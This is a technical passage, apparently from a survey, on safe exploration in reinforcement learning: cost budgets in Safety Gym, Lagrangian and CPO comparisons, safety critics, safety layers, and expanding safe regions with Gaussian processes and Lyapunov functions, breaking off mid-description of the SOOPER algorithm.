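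Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both became good at earning the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems, as expected, because neither had any means of dealing with such problems. The grids are meant as a minimal check, because an algorithm that is unsafe in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, but passing the check is much weaker evidence that an algorithm is safe than failing it is that the algorithm is unsafe.

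The performance function also combines safety and task success in one score. An agent that stands still for 100 steps harms nothing but scores −100, far less than the agent that ruins the box. Later benchmarks report reward and harm separately.

### Robots, hazards and a budget of 25

Only one of the grids was designed to measure safe exploration. In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* introduced a larger set of tasks for this purpose. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes them in detail. Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

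Various things get in the way:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter
- fragile vases
- fixed pillars
- buttons that are not the current target
- "gremlins", which are objects that move around

Each combination of robot and task has three difficulty levels. The easiest level has no hazards, which leaves 18 environments for testing safety. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

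In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Users set the budget themselves. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5 per cent of steps. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) and Doggo for 100 million (100,000 episodes).

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark after some of the software it relied on lost support. They added a racing car, a four-legged robot called Ant, speed limits, tasks the agent must solve from camera images alone, and tasks for several agents. They also ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Because they adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking, scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable. The budget of 25 has become a convention, and SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*,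 the documentation for the accompanying algorithm library, also uses it.

### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. Two were PPO and TRPO, standard methods that ignore costs. The others were Lagrangian versions of those two, and CPO.

The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each. All figures are relative to PPO. "Violation" is how much the final cost exceeds the budget, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

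| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

For example, if PPO's agent ended training with a cost of 125 per episode, which is 100 over budget, then by these ratios CPO's agent would be 59 over budget and the Lagrangian agents only two or three over.

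The Lagrangian agents gave up most of their return to stay within budget. On the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's return. On Doggo it earned 5 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing, so these agents stayed within budget largely by failing at the task. CPO earned 55 per cent of PPO's return on Doggo, but its violation was slightly larger than that of PPO, which had no budget.

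In Achiam and colleagues' experiments two years earlier, CPO had kept to its limits and the Lagrangian method had not. Ray and colleagues blame the approximations CPO makes when it solves for each update, and infer that the new environments were harder. Their explanation is plausible because the two methods correct mistakes differently. If CPO regularly underestimates the next policy's cost, each correction falls short, and the next one relies on the same kind of prediction. A Lagrangian multiplier adds up the measured excess, so it keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit.

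The comparison was not entirely even, because CPO ran without the learned failure predictor that had given it a safety margin in 2017. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and warn that none of the algorithms may have been at its best. But *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, reports a similar pattern. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while methods based on CPO sacrificed safety to keep rewards high, especially on complex robots. On robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward, and methods that correct the policy's actions in a separate layer did well on both reward and safety.

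Massiani and colleagues present their theorem about finite penalties as an explanation for the 2019 result. It can explain only part of that result, because the theorem concerns a fixed penalty and an agent that never fails, whereas the Lagrangian agents had a changing penalty and were allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode.

### Fixed and learned multipliers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much results depend on the multiplier, which the 2019 comparison did not show. They used four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot and a budget of 25. For each task they chose 25 fixed multipliers, from zero to a maximum of between 2 and 8, and trained agents for 10 million steps with ten random seeds, each of which set the random numbers for one training run. They then compared the results with those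 from a multiplier that the algorithm adjusted during training.

The best fixed multiplier differed from task to task and followed no simple rule. It rose with difficulty across the first three tasks, then dropped for the hardest. Values above the best one greatly reduced the agent's reward. A fixed multiplier is therefore a poor choice in an unknown environment, since the designer would have to run many unsafe agents to find the right value. The experiments did not rescale rewards as Stooke and colleagues had proposed, which might make the best values more alike.

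The learned multiplier matched the best fixed one on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two, although training on the hardest task had not fully converged. Spoor and colleagues attribute the advantage to the learned multiplier starting near zero. The agent first learns the task with little penalty for harm and then has to come back within its budget. An agent with a fixed multiplier is more cautious from the start, so it does less harm during training.

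The comparison also included the PID controller, with its derivative term switched off. The table shows how often the agent was over budget after it first reached the limit.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | limit never reached |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

A figure close to 50 per cent is not surprising for a method that aims for an average of exactly 25, because random variation alone will put the agent above the limit about half the time. The PID controller made the multiplier steadier on every task but reduced violations on only two. The comparison included only one setting of the controller, so a better-tuned one might have done well on every task. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) had already found that results depend heavily on how fast the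 multiplier changes.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods approach the limit over time and should not count as inherently safe. They suggest it may make more sense to deploy the best policy found during training than to try to reduce violations while training. This is reasonable in a simulator, but it means giving up on safe exploration.

### Counting violations throughout training

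Other researchers still try to reduce violations during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, went further and logged violations from the first update to the last. In their method, SDLA, the multiplier can rise before the average cost reaches the budget. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated walking robots that had to keep to a speed limit, again with a budget of 25:

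| Robot | Method | Final reward | Final cost | Updates over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% |
| Ant | SDLA | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |
| Walker2d | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,982 | 13.5 | 41.7% |
| Walker2d | SDLA | 3,147 | 14.2 | 13.0% |

PPO-Lagrangian and SDLA both end within budget on the Ant and Walker2d robots and earn similar rewards. But in the training logs, for which Yu and colleagues reran PPO-Lagrangian, it was over budget about six times as often as SDLA on Ant and three times as often on Walker2d.

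They also report the average excess over the budget across all updates. Dividing it by the share of updates over budget roughly estimates the size of a typical violation. This estimate fell from about 8.4 to 2.7 on Ant. It barely changed on Walker2d, from about 11.7 to 10.8, so SDLA made violations rarer there but not much milder. SDLA was still over budget in 27 per cent of updates on a swimming robot.

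Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. SDLA was the only method tested whose average cost was within budget in all 18 settings. In six of them, it also scored higher than human players. In one of these six, it scored 44 to the humans' 35, but its cost was 4.67 compared with their 1.22. Both costs were within the budget of 5, so they count as equally safe by the benchmark's standard.

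### How the measure changes the ranking

A method can look safe on one measure and unsafe on another. The numbers in this table are invented and describe three agents, each trained for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25.

| Agent | Average cost at the end | Total cost over training | Worst single episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | **15** | 600,000 | 300 |
| E | 24 | **260,000** | 900 |
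| F | 30 | 400,000 | **90** |

Agent D learned the task first and safe behavior later. Agent E behaved safely from the start, except in one episode when it got stuck against a pillar for 900 steps. Agent F always went slightly over budget. D is the best choice if the agent is trained in a simulator and then deployed. If training happens in a real warehouse, E does the least damage overall, but F is better if pushing against something for 900 steps could be fatal.

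Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate along with the final return and final cost. They prefer it to a count of violations because it includes all harm, even harm within the budget. It also lets readers compare training runs of different lengths. The three agents had cost rates of 0.060, 0.026 and 0.040, all above the 0.025 needed to stay within budget on average throughout training.

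The cost rate, which is total cost divided by the number of training steps, has two acknowledged weaknesses. Wildly varying costs can produce the same rate as steady ones, and a long run can dilute early harm. For example, if an agent causes 100,000 units of cost in its first million steps and 0.02 per step from then on, its cost rate falls from 0.1 after one million steps to 0.028 after ten million, although the early damage is the same.

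The ranking rule also matters. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that ends over budget below every agent that ends within it, which puts F last. Yu and colleagues report the share of updates over budget, which counts an average cost of 26 the same as one of 260. Spoor and colleagues start counting only when an agent first reaches the limit. This leaves out the early phase, when a learned multiplier does the most harm, and gives no score to the one agent that never reached the limit.

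### What these tests can support

The benchmarks are useful for exposing methods that fail to control costs even under favourable conditions, as CPO did in 2019. Doing well on them is weaker evidence that a method would be safe elsewhere.

These comparisons used few training runs. Ray and colleagues ran three seeds per environment, Yu and colleagues five, and Spoor and colleagues six for the PID comparison. In Yu and colleagues' five runs on Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost averaged 13.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. Costs cannot be negative, and five runs with that average could not vary this much if all of them ended within the budget of 25. At least one run must therefore have exceeded the budget, even though the average was well below it.

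The cost signal also simplifies harm. By default, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for a step whether it clips the edge of a hazard circle or hits a gremlin at full speed. A method that limits this cost well may still allow a few severe collisions.

The agents receive much prior knowledge. The simulator detects every unsafe contact and reports it immediately, and in Safety Gym each distance sensor responds to only one kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether something is a vase or a pillar. Outside a simulator, someone has to build a detector for harm, and the detector may miss some harms. Critics of budgets object that a badly designed cost function only moves the problem of specifying the right goal elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human judgements, as they can learn rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people carries over from one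 task to another. This seems right, but experiments that give the agent a perfect cost signal do not test it.

Above all, the robots in these tests can fail without lasting consequences. Every Safety Gym episode runs for its full 1,000 steps whatever the robot hits, and the next one starts with everything repaired. A Point robot that kept exactly to its budget throughout training would still behave unsafely on 250,000 steps, and a Doggo on 2.5 million. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five algorithms in the 2019 comparison can do this.

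## Learning from past failures which actions to avoid

Penalties and budgets change the policy gradually, so an agent may repeat a harmful action many times before training discourages it. A filter can act immediately by checking each action the agent proposes and blocking those that look too dangerous. This requires an estimate of how likely each action is to end in failure, which the agent usually learns from earlier failures, either its own or those in existing records.

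### How a safety critic works

A *safety critic*, $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$, estimates the probability that the agent will fail later if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Lipton and colleagues' fear model predicted failure only within a fixed number of steps. A safety critic has no fixed horizon because it learns by *bootstrapping*, as Q-learning and SARSA do, updating each estimate using its estimate for the next step.

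Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a neural network towards the target

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \leftarrow I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. This is SARSA's rule with the failure signal in place of the reward, except that nothing after a failure counts.

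With their default discount, $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$, a robot certain to fall on its next step has an estimated risk of 0.7, and one certain to fall in two steps has a risk of 0.49. If the fall is seven steps away, the estimated risk is only 0.08, below their default threshold of 0.1, so the filter can let the robot leave the viability kernel if the failure comes late enough. A higher discount gives later failures more weight, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that if it is too high, high risk estimates spread to so many states that the critic can hardly tell safe ones from unsafe ones.

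Suppose a walking robot has three possible actions and the threshold is 0.1:

| Action | Policy's probability | Estimated risk | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stride | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Short stride | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Stand still | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The filter rejects the long stride and rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average estimated risk falls from 0.176 to 0.065. If all three actions were above the threshold, the robot would take the one with the lowest risk.

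The estimates also depend on what the agent does next. If the training data come from a reckless early policy, even standing still looks dangerous, because a risky step usually followed. SARSA undervalued the cells at the cliff's edge for a similar reason. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent runs in which the filter was on.

### Where the first failures happen

In Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the agent first trains in a practice environment where failures are tolerable. There it favours actions just below the risk threshold to learn where the boundary lies. It then transfers the critic and policy to a harder task.

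In one simulated test, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second for 500,000 steps and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time during the second stage, while an agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In a small navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, SQRL's agent fell about 1 per cent of the time after 50,000 practice steps. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube practised for a million steps. It dropped the cube less often than the agents trained by other methods, but an unfiltered agent became better at turning the cube.

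Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second stage stays below the risk threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- The practice data cover every state and action the agent meets later.
- Every safe state offers a safe action.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above the threshold.

The second assumption is very strong, because it means the agent has already practised everything it will need. The fourth excludes cases where small risks add up. An action that causes a fall one time in a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one fall in a hundred attempts. With a discount factor of 0.7, a critic would estimate the risk of repeating it indefinitely at about 0.02, so the filter would allow it every time.

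Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train their agent directly on the task, without the practice environment. The agent receives only a signal that a failure has occurred. They accept that it must fail a few times, but try to limit these failures by training the critic to overestimate danger. An extra term in the training objective raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Actions that the policy favours but the agent has seldom tried therefore get higher risk estimates than the data alone would support.

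The risk threshold also depends on recent failures. It is $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the last batch of episodes. When $\hat V$ exceeds $\chi$, the threshold is negative, so no action meets it and the agent takes the least risky of up to 100 actions sampled from its policy.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound that, with high probability, holds for each new policy's chance of failure. It is CPO's bound with $\chi$ as the budget, plus a sampling error and minus $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. The earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, let CPO exceed its limit by 140. Cancelling that excess would require a $\Delta$ of 1.4, but an overestimate of a probability cannot exceed 1. They also prove that if the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$,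 the total number of failures over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so training four times as long only doubles the bound.

In tests on five simulated tasks, such as pushing a block across a table without toppling it, the method cut the rate of failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. Failures usually dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, but even with a limit of zero, quite a few occurred because the critic's early estimates were poor. On the walking task, the robot started training with a controller that could already keep it standing.

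### What replaces a dangerous action

SQRL and the conservative critic both sample another action from the same policy, which works only if that policy can produce a safe one. A policy that has learned to drive at full speed may almost never choose to brake. Recovery RL therefore trains a second policy solely to reduce the estimated risk. When the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

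The task policy then trains as if its own proposed action had led to what happened next. Without this relabelling, it cannot connect its proposed actions with their results, and in Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments it rarely completed the task.

The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded transitions that include violations. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. They supplied 20,000 transitions for a simulated task that involved lifting one block from among others without toppling any. The method still worked well with 1,000, but not with fewer.

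Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method on six simulated tasks. It scored about three times higher on a real da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use camera images to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. The robot test had three runs per method. The ratio does not fully measure safety, because an agent with 99 successes and 9 collisions scores 10, the same as one with 9 successes and no collisions.

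In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the agent out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in such cases. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports the same pattern in a version of Cart-Pole, where all the mistakes happened after a separate safety policy had taken over. The quality of that policy varied greatly between training runs. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs of exploration, and the worst led to more than 25.

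An older design uses the second policy to take the agent back to where it started. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), for example, a reset policy takes over when its value estimate drops too low. This applies Moldovan and Abbeel's idea that the agent should stay able to return, but in an environment without a map. The agent has to practise returning, and sometimes fail, before its estimates become reliable.

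Thananjeyan and colleagues object that going all the way back is often impractical or inefficient, so their recovery policy only aims for a nearby safe state. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the critic from *Leave No Trace* for their comparison. With that critic, the failure rate also fell to nearly zero, but later in training than with the conservative critic.

A *safety layer* changes the proposed action only as much as necessary. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed it for systems with a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. A neural network learns how sensitive this quantity $c$ is to each part of the action, which gives a prediction one step ahead:

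$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer replaces the action $a$ with the closest one that meets it:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 27, the sensitivities are $(2, 1)$ and the proposed action is $(1, 3)$. The predicted rise is 5 degrees, 2 more than the limit allows, so $\lambda = 2/5 = 0.4$. The corrected action is $(0.2, 2.6)$, and its predicted rise is 3 degrees. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

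For each task, Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions. In simulation, the agent then learned to control an object in a bounded region without violating any limits, not counting violations during the random episodes. The layer also looks only one step ahead, which suits systems that respond quickly. To allow for inertia, Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries, but a heavy vehicle at high speed would need a much larger margin.

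### Feasible sets and uncertain models

Two methods from 2026 estimate more directly which states are safe. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) learn a policy's *feasible set*, the states from which that policy will never break a limit. This set may be smaller than the viability kernel. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop within 40 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it is in the viability kernel when it is 50 metres from a wall. But if its policy brakes half as hard, it needs 80 metres, so the same state is outside that policy's feasible set.

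Their function resembles a safety critic for states:

$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x')\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is 0 in a safe state and approaches 1 as the violation becomes more severe. If computed exactly, $F$ would be zero in the feasible set and positive everywhere else.

The method uses $F$ to find the policy change that would reduce risk fastest, rather than to block actions. It compares this change with the one that would raise the return fastest. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and then combines them. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update raises the return and lowers the risk.

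They tested the method on a simulated car approaching an obstacle, where the true stopping boundary is known. The learned boundary followed it closely except in regions the agent had rarely explored. The final policy stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states, and its cost averaged 1.05 per cent above the optimum. CPO also stopped the car in time, but its cost was 39 per cent above the optimum.

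On Safety-Gymnasium's goal task with the Car robot, the violation rate was 0.48 per cent in the last tenth of training, compared with 48 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. For the racing car, it was 4.5 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for FRI, an earlier feasible-set method, but the return was only about half of FRI's. These figures leave out the start of training, when the agent has no useful estimate of risk.

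*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* tries to reduce the early failures by training the filter inside a learned model, where failures do no damage. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, uses seven neural networks to predict the next state. If their predictions differ too much, the method treats them as unreliable. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each simulated step that is safe and predictable, and −100 for failing or reaching a state where the predictions are unreliable.

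Like the safety layer, the filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. As the agent gathers real data, the model improves and the trusted region grows, so the filter permits more actions.

In a Cart-Pole task where the cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track, the agent failed at most once in each of ten runs. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it failed at least a hundred times less often than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods. In a separate check on Cart-Pole, every prediction tested inside the trusted region had an error below 0.01.

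However, the failure count excludes a first phase of data collection without safety constraints. This phase took 30,000 steps for Cart-Pole and 4 million for the walker. Since an episode lasts at most 500 steps, the walker ran for at least 8,000 episodes before it had any protection. The initial data came from controllers that could already balance, with random actions mixed in, but logs from another controller could replace this data.

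### Whether the agent has to meet a danger first

The main objection to all these methods also applies to penalties: a critic can learn about a danger only from examples of it.

| Method | What it needs before it can protect the agent | Where early failures happen |
|---|---|---|
| SQRL | 50,000 to 1 million practice steps | Practice environment |
| Conservative critic | Failures during the task | The task itself |
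| Recovery RL | Recorded violations, among 1,000 or more transitions in one task | Supervised data collection or old logs |
| Reset policy | Attempts to return, including failed ones | Wherever it practises |
| Safety layer | 1,000 random episodes and a measurable limit | Data collection |
| Learned feasible set | Violations during the task | The task itself |
| Dyna-SAuR | 30,000 to 4 million steps and a definition of failure | Data collection |

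Moving the failures to a practice environment is a good solution if that environment is realistic enough. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest practising in simulation, at low speed or with a person present. They found that SQRL still worked when they raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25 per cent after practice, but this was a moderate change within the same simulator. A robot that has only practised slowly may have learned nothing about skidding at full speed.

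Learning from recorded failures causes no new damage, and for some dangers, such as car accidents, many records already exist. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' block-lifting task, Recovery RL did much worse without training on the recorded data, but only somewhat worse when the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after that training. Records are most useful if they show many different ways of failing. Thananjeyan and colleagues could get this variety by causing collisions on purpose, but that would be unacceptable with a passenger aircraft.

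The critic can plausibly transfer between tasks when the danger stays the same. Falling is a failure whether the robot is walking at 0.3 or 0.4 metres per second, so the critic doesn't have to be retrained from scratch when the reward changes. In the cube task, however, the filter made the agent too cautious for the larger turns that the new task required.

The objection applies least to the safety layer, whose network can learn from ordinary safe data how actions change a measured quantity. An agent that has seen the temperature rise from 23 to 24 and from 24 to 25 can predict that a similar action will raise it from 27 to 28, even if it has never been that hot. Such predictions require a sensor for the right quantity and a system that responds smoothly. Many failures give no such warning, for example when a robot's grip looks firm until the object slips.

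### Dangers of a new kind

A neural network produces an estimate for any input, even a state unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a household robot's critic has learned only from falls on flat floors, and the robot reaches the top of a staircase. If the camera image resembles an ordinary floor, the critic may estimate a low risk. Even a conservative critic may make this mistake, because its extra training term directly raises the estimates only for states the agent has already visited. Srinivasan and colleagues leave such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

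Treating uncertainty as a reason to stop offers more protection. Dyna-SAuR's filter would keep the robot off the stairs if its networks disagreed about what would happen there, even though none had been trained on a fall downstairs. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* gives some evidence that disagreement can serve as a warning. In a typical failed episode, the safety policy's critics disagreed sharply just before the mistake, which suggests that the policy had trained little on those states. But networks trained on the same floors could all make the same wrong prediction.

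A critic trained on past failures does not learn to avoid harms that the failure signal leaves out. If the designers count only falls as failures, a robot can leave a tap running and flood the kitchen without recording a failure, and more data will only strengthen the critic's prediction that leaving the tap running is safe.

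## Exploring outward from a cautious starting policy

An agent can avoid some dangers without first encountering them if it starts in a region, or with a policy, already known to be safe and goes further only when its data indicate that the next step is also safe. Each step provides new data, which may show that another step is safe.

### Widening a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm that explores this way on a map with finitely many states. Each state has a safety value, and the agent must avoid states whose value is below a limit $h$. The agent does not know these values, but it can take a noisy measurement in any state it visits. It starts in a small set of states known to be safe.

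A *Gaussian process* turns the measurements into predictions. This statistical model gives a best estimate for every state, including unvisited ones, and an interval that should contain the true value. The interval is narrow near measured states and wider further away. Let $l(s')$ be the lower end of the interval in state $s'$. SafeMDP treats a new state $s$ as safe if some state $s'$ in the safe region satisfies

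$$l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the safety value.

Suppose that the limit is 0, $L$ is 2, and the interval in one safe state runs from 4 to 8. The agent can rely only on the lower end, 4, so it treats states within a distance of 2 as safe. A state at a distance of 3 is still off limits, but it would be safe if the true value were 8, so the first state is worth measuring again. The agent uses the pessimistic end of the interval to decide where it may go and the optimistic end to decide what is worth measuring. Before it enters a new state, it also checks that it can get there and back through safe states.

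Under the paper's assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that it could safely reach, up to a chosen measurement accuracy. The measurement noise must be bounded, and the agent must know $L$ and a bound on the safety function's norm. It must also know where every action leads, so only part of its environment is unknown.

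In the simulated Mars test, the rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that chose measurements without considering whether they might expand the safe region was also safe, but it covered only a small part of the area.

The theorem does not cover this test because the test used much narrower intervals than the theorem requires. With $\delta = 0.05$, the intervals would have to extend more than 300 standard deviations to either side of the estimate by the hundredth measurement. In the test, they extended about 1.4 standard deviations, and the researchers tuned the model to get both safe and useful exploration.

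Gaussian processes are also slow. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for every cell of the map. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a fixed distance $\lambda$, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has.

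CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation. But averaging over a distance $\lambda$ can cause an error of up to $L\lambda$, which more data will not remove. With $L = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent always has to allow for an error of 1. The method still requires prior knowledge of $L$, some safe states and where the agent's actions lead.

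### Learning how the system moves

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) relaxed the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. The agent starts with an approximate model, for example one based on the laws of physics, and learns the model's errors from data. It also has a policy that can return the system to a target state from a small region around that state.

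To check whether a larger region is safe, the agent uses a *Lyapunov function*, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from within a certain height leads downhill, the system can never climb out of that part of the bowl, and it eventually settles at the bottom. The agent therefore only has to check single steps, but it must do so throughout the region.

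Suppose the system is at height 4 and the model predicts the next step will take it to 3.2, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 3.7, which is still downhill. From height 9, the prediction is 8.7 with the same uncertainty, and the worst case of 9.2 is uphill, so height 9 is outside the region. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, the worst case falls to 8.9 and the region can grow. The agent may try unusual actions inside the region as long as the worst-case result is also inside.

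The team tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction, so the first policy pushed too weakly and was safe only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the agent had a much larger safe region and a better policy, and the pendulum had never fallen. As with SafeMDP, the intervals in the experiment were narrower than those in the theorem.

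The method is hard to apply to complex machines because it divides the space of states into cells and checks each one. With 100 cells per dimension, a pendulum with two dimensions needs 10,000 checks, and a machine with six needs a trillion. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds that the method relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every time step.

### How far the safe region can grow

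A better model lets the agent safely explore a larger region, where it can collect data to improve the model further. In February 2026, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* analysed where this process ends. Its model lists every possible next state for each state-action pair. A pair belongs to the *feasible zone* if every next state on its list satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that forms another pair in the zone.

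Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and the strength of its brakes is uncertain. They might slow it by anywhere from 4 to 8 metres per second squared, so it could need up to 50 metres to stop. Testing the brakes far from the wall might narrow the range to between 5.5 and 6.5. The car would then need at most about 36 metres, so it could safely collect data closer to the wall.

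The paper's algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to shorten the lists. It stops at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve. The paper proves that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reveal something about the environment outside, which requires some form of continuity. For example, if a road might turn to ice at any point, tests on dry tarmac do not show that the next metre is safe.

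In tests on classic control tasks, the algorithm reached an equilibrium within a few rounds and violated no constraints. It approximated one step because finding the least uncertain model exactly is NP-hard. The analysis covers only deterministic environments.

### SOOPER: when to hand over control

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) applies the same principle to problems with many dimensions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious *prior policy* that may earn little reward but keeps the expected cost within a budget $d$. This policy might come from a simulator or existing records.

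After each episode, the agent fits a model to all its data. For each state and action, the model predicts the next state, $\mu_n(s,a)$, and gives an uncertainty, $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The *plausible models* are all those that satisfy

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

for every state and action, and that were also plausible after every earlier episode. If the model predicts that a car will be at 2 metres, with $\sigma_n = 0.1$ and $\beta_n = 2$, any position between 1.8 and 2.2 metres is plausible.

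Ideally, the agent would calculate the prior policy's expected cost under the worst plausible model. Since this would take too long, SOOPER uses the predicted model and adds a charge for uncertainty:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\right]$$

This forecast assumes that the agent takes action $a$ now and follows the prior policy from then on. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the forecast is at least as high as the worst-case cost. The theoretical value of $\lambda$ can be very large. For example, it is 5,940 with a discount rate of 0.99, four state dimensions, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1, and both the costs and the kernel (the model's measure of similarity) at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 to the forecast for a single step.

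Before each action, SOOPER adds the forecast to the cost so far in the episode. The agent takes its own action if the total is below the budget, and otherwise the prior policy takes over:

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

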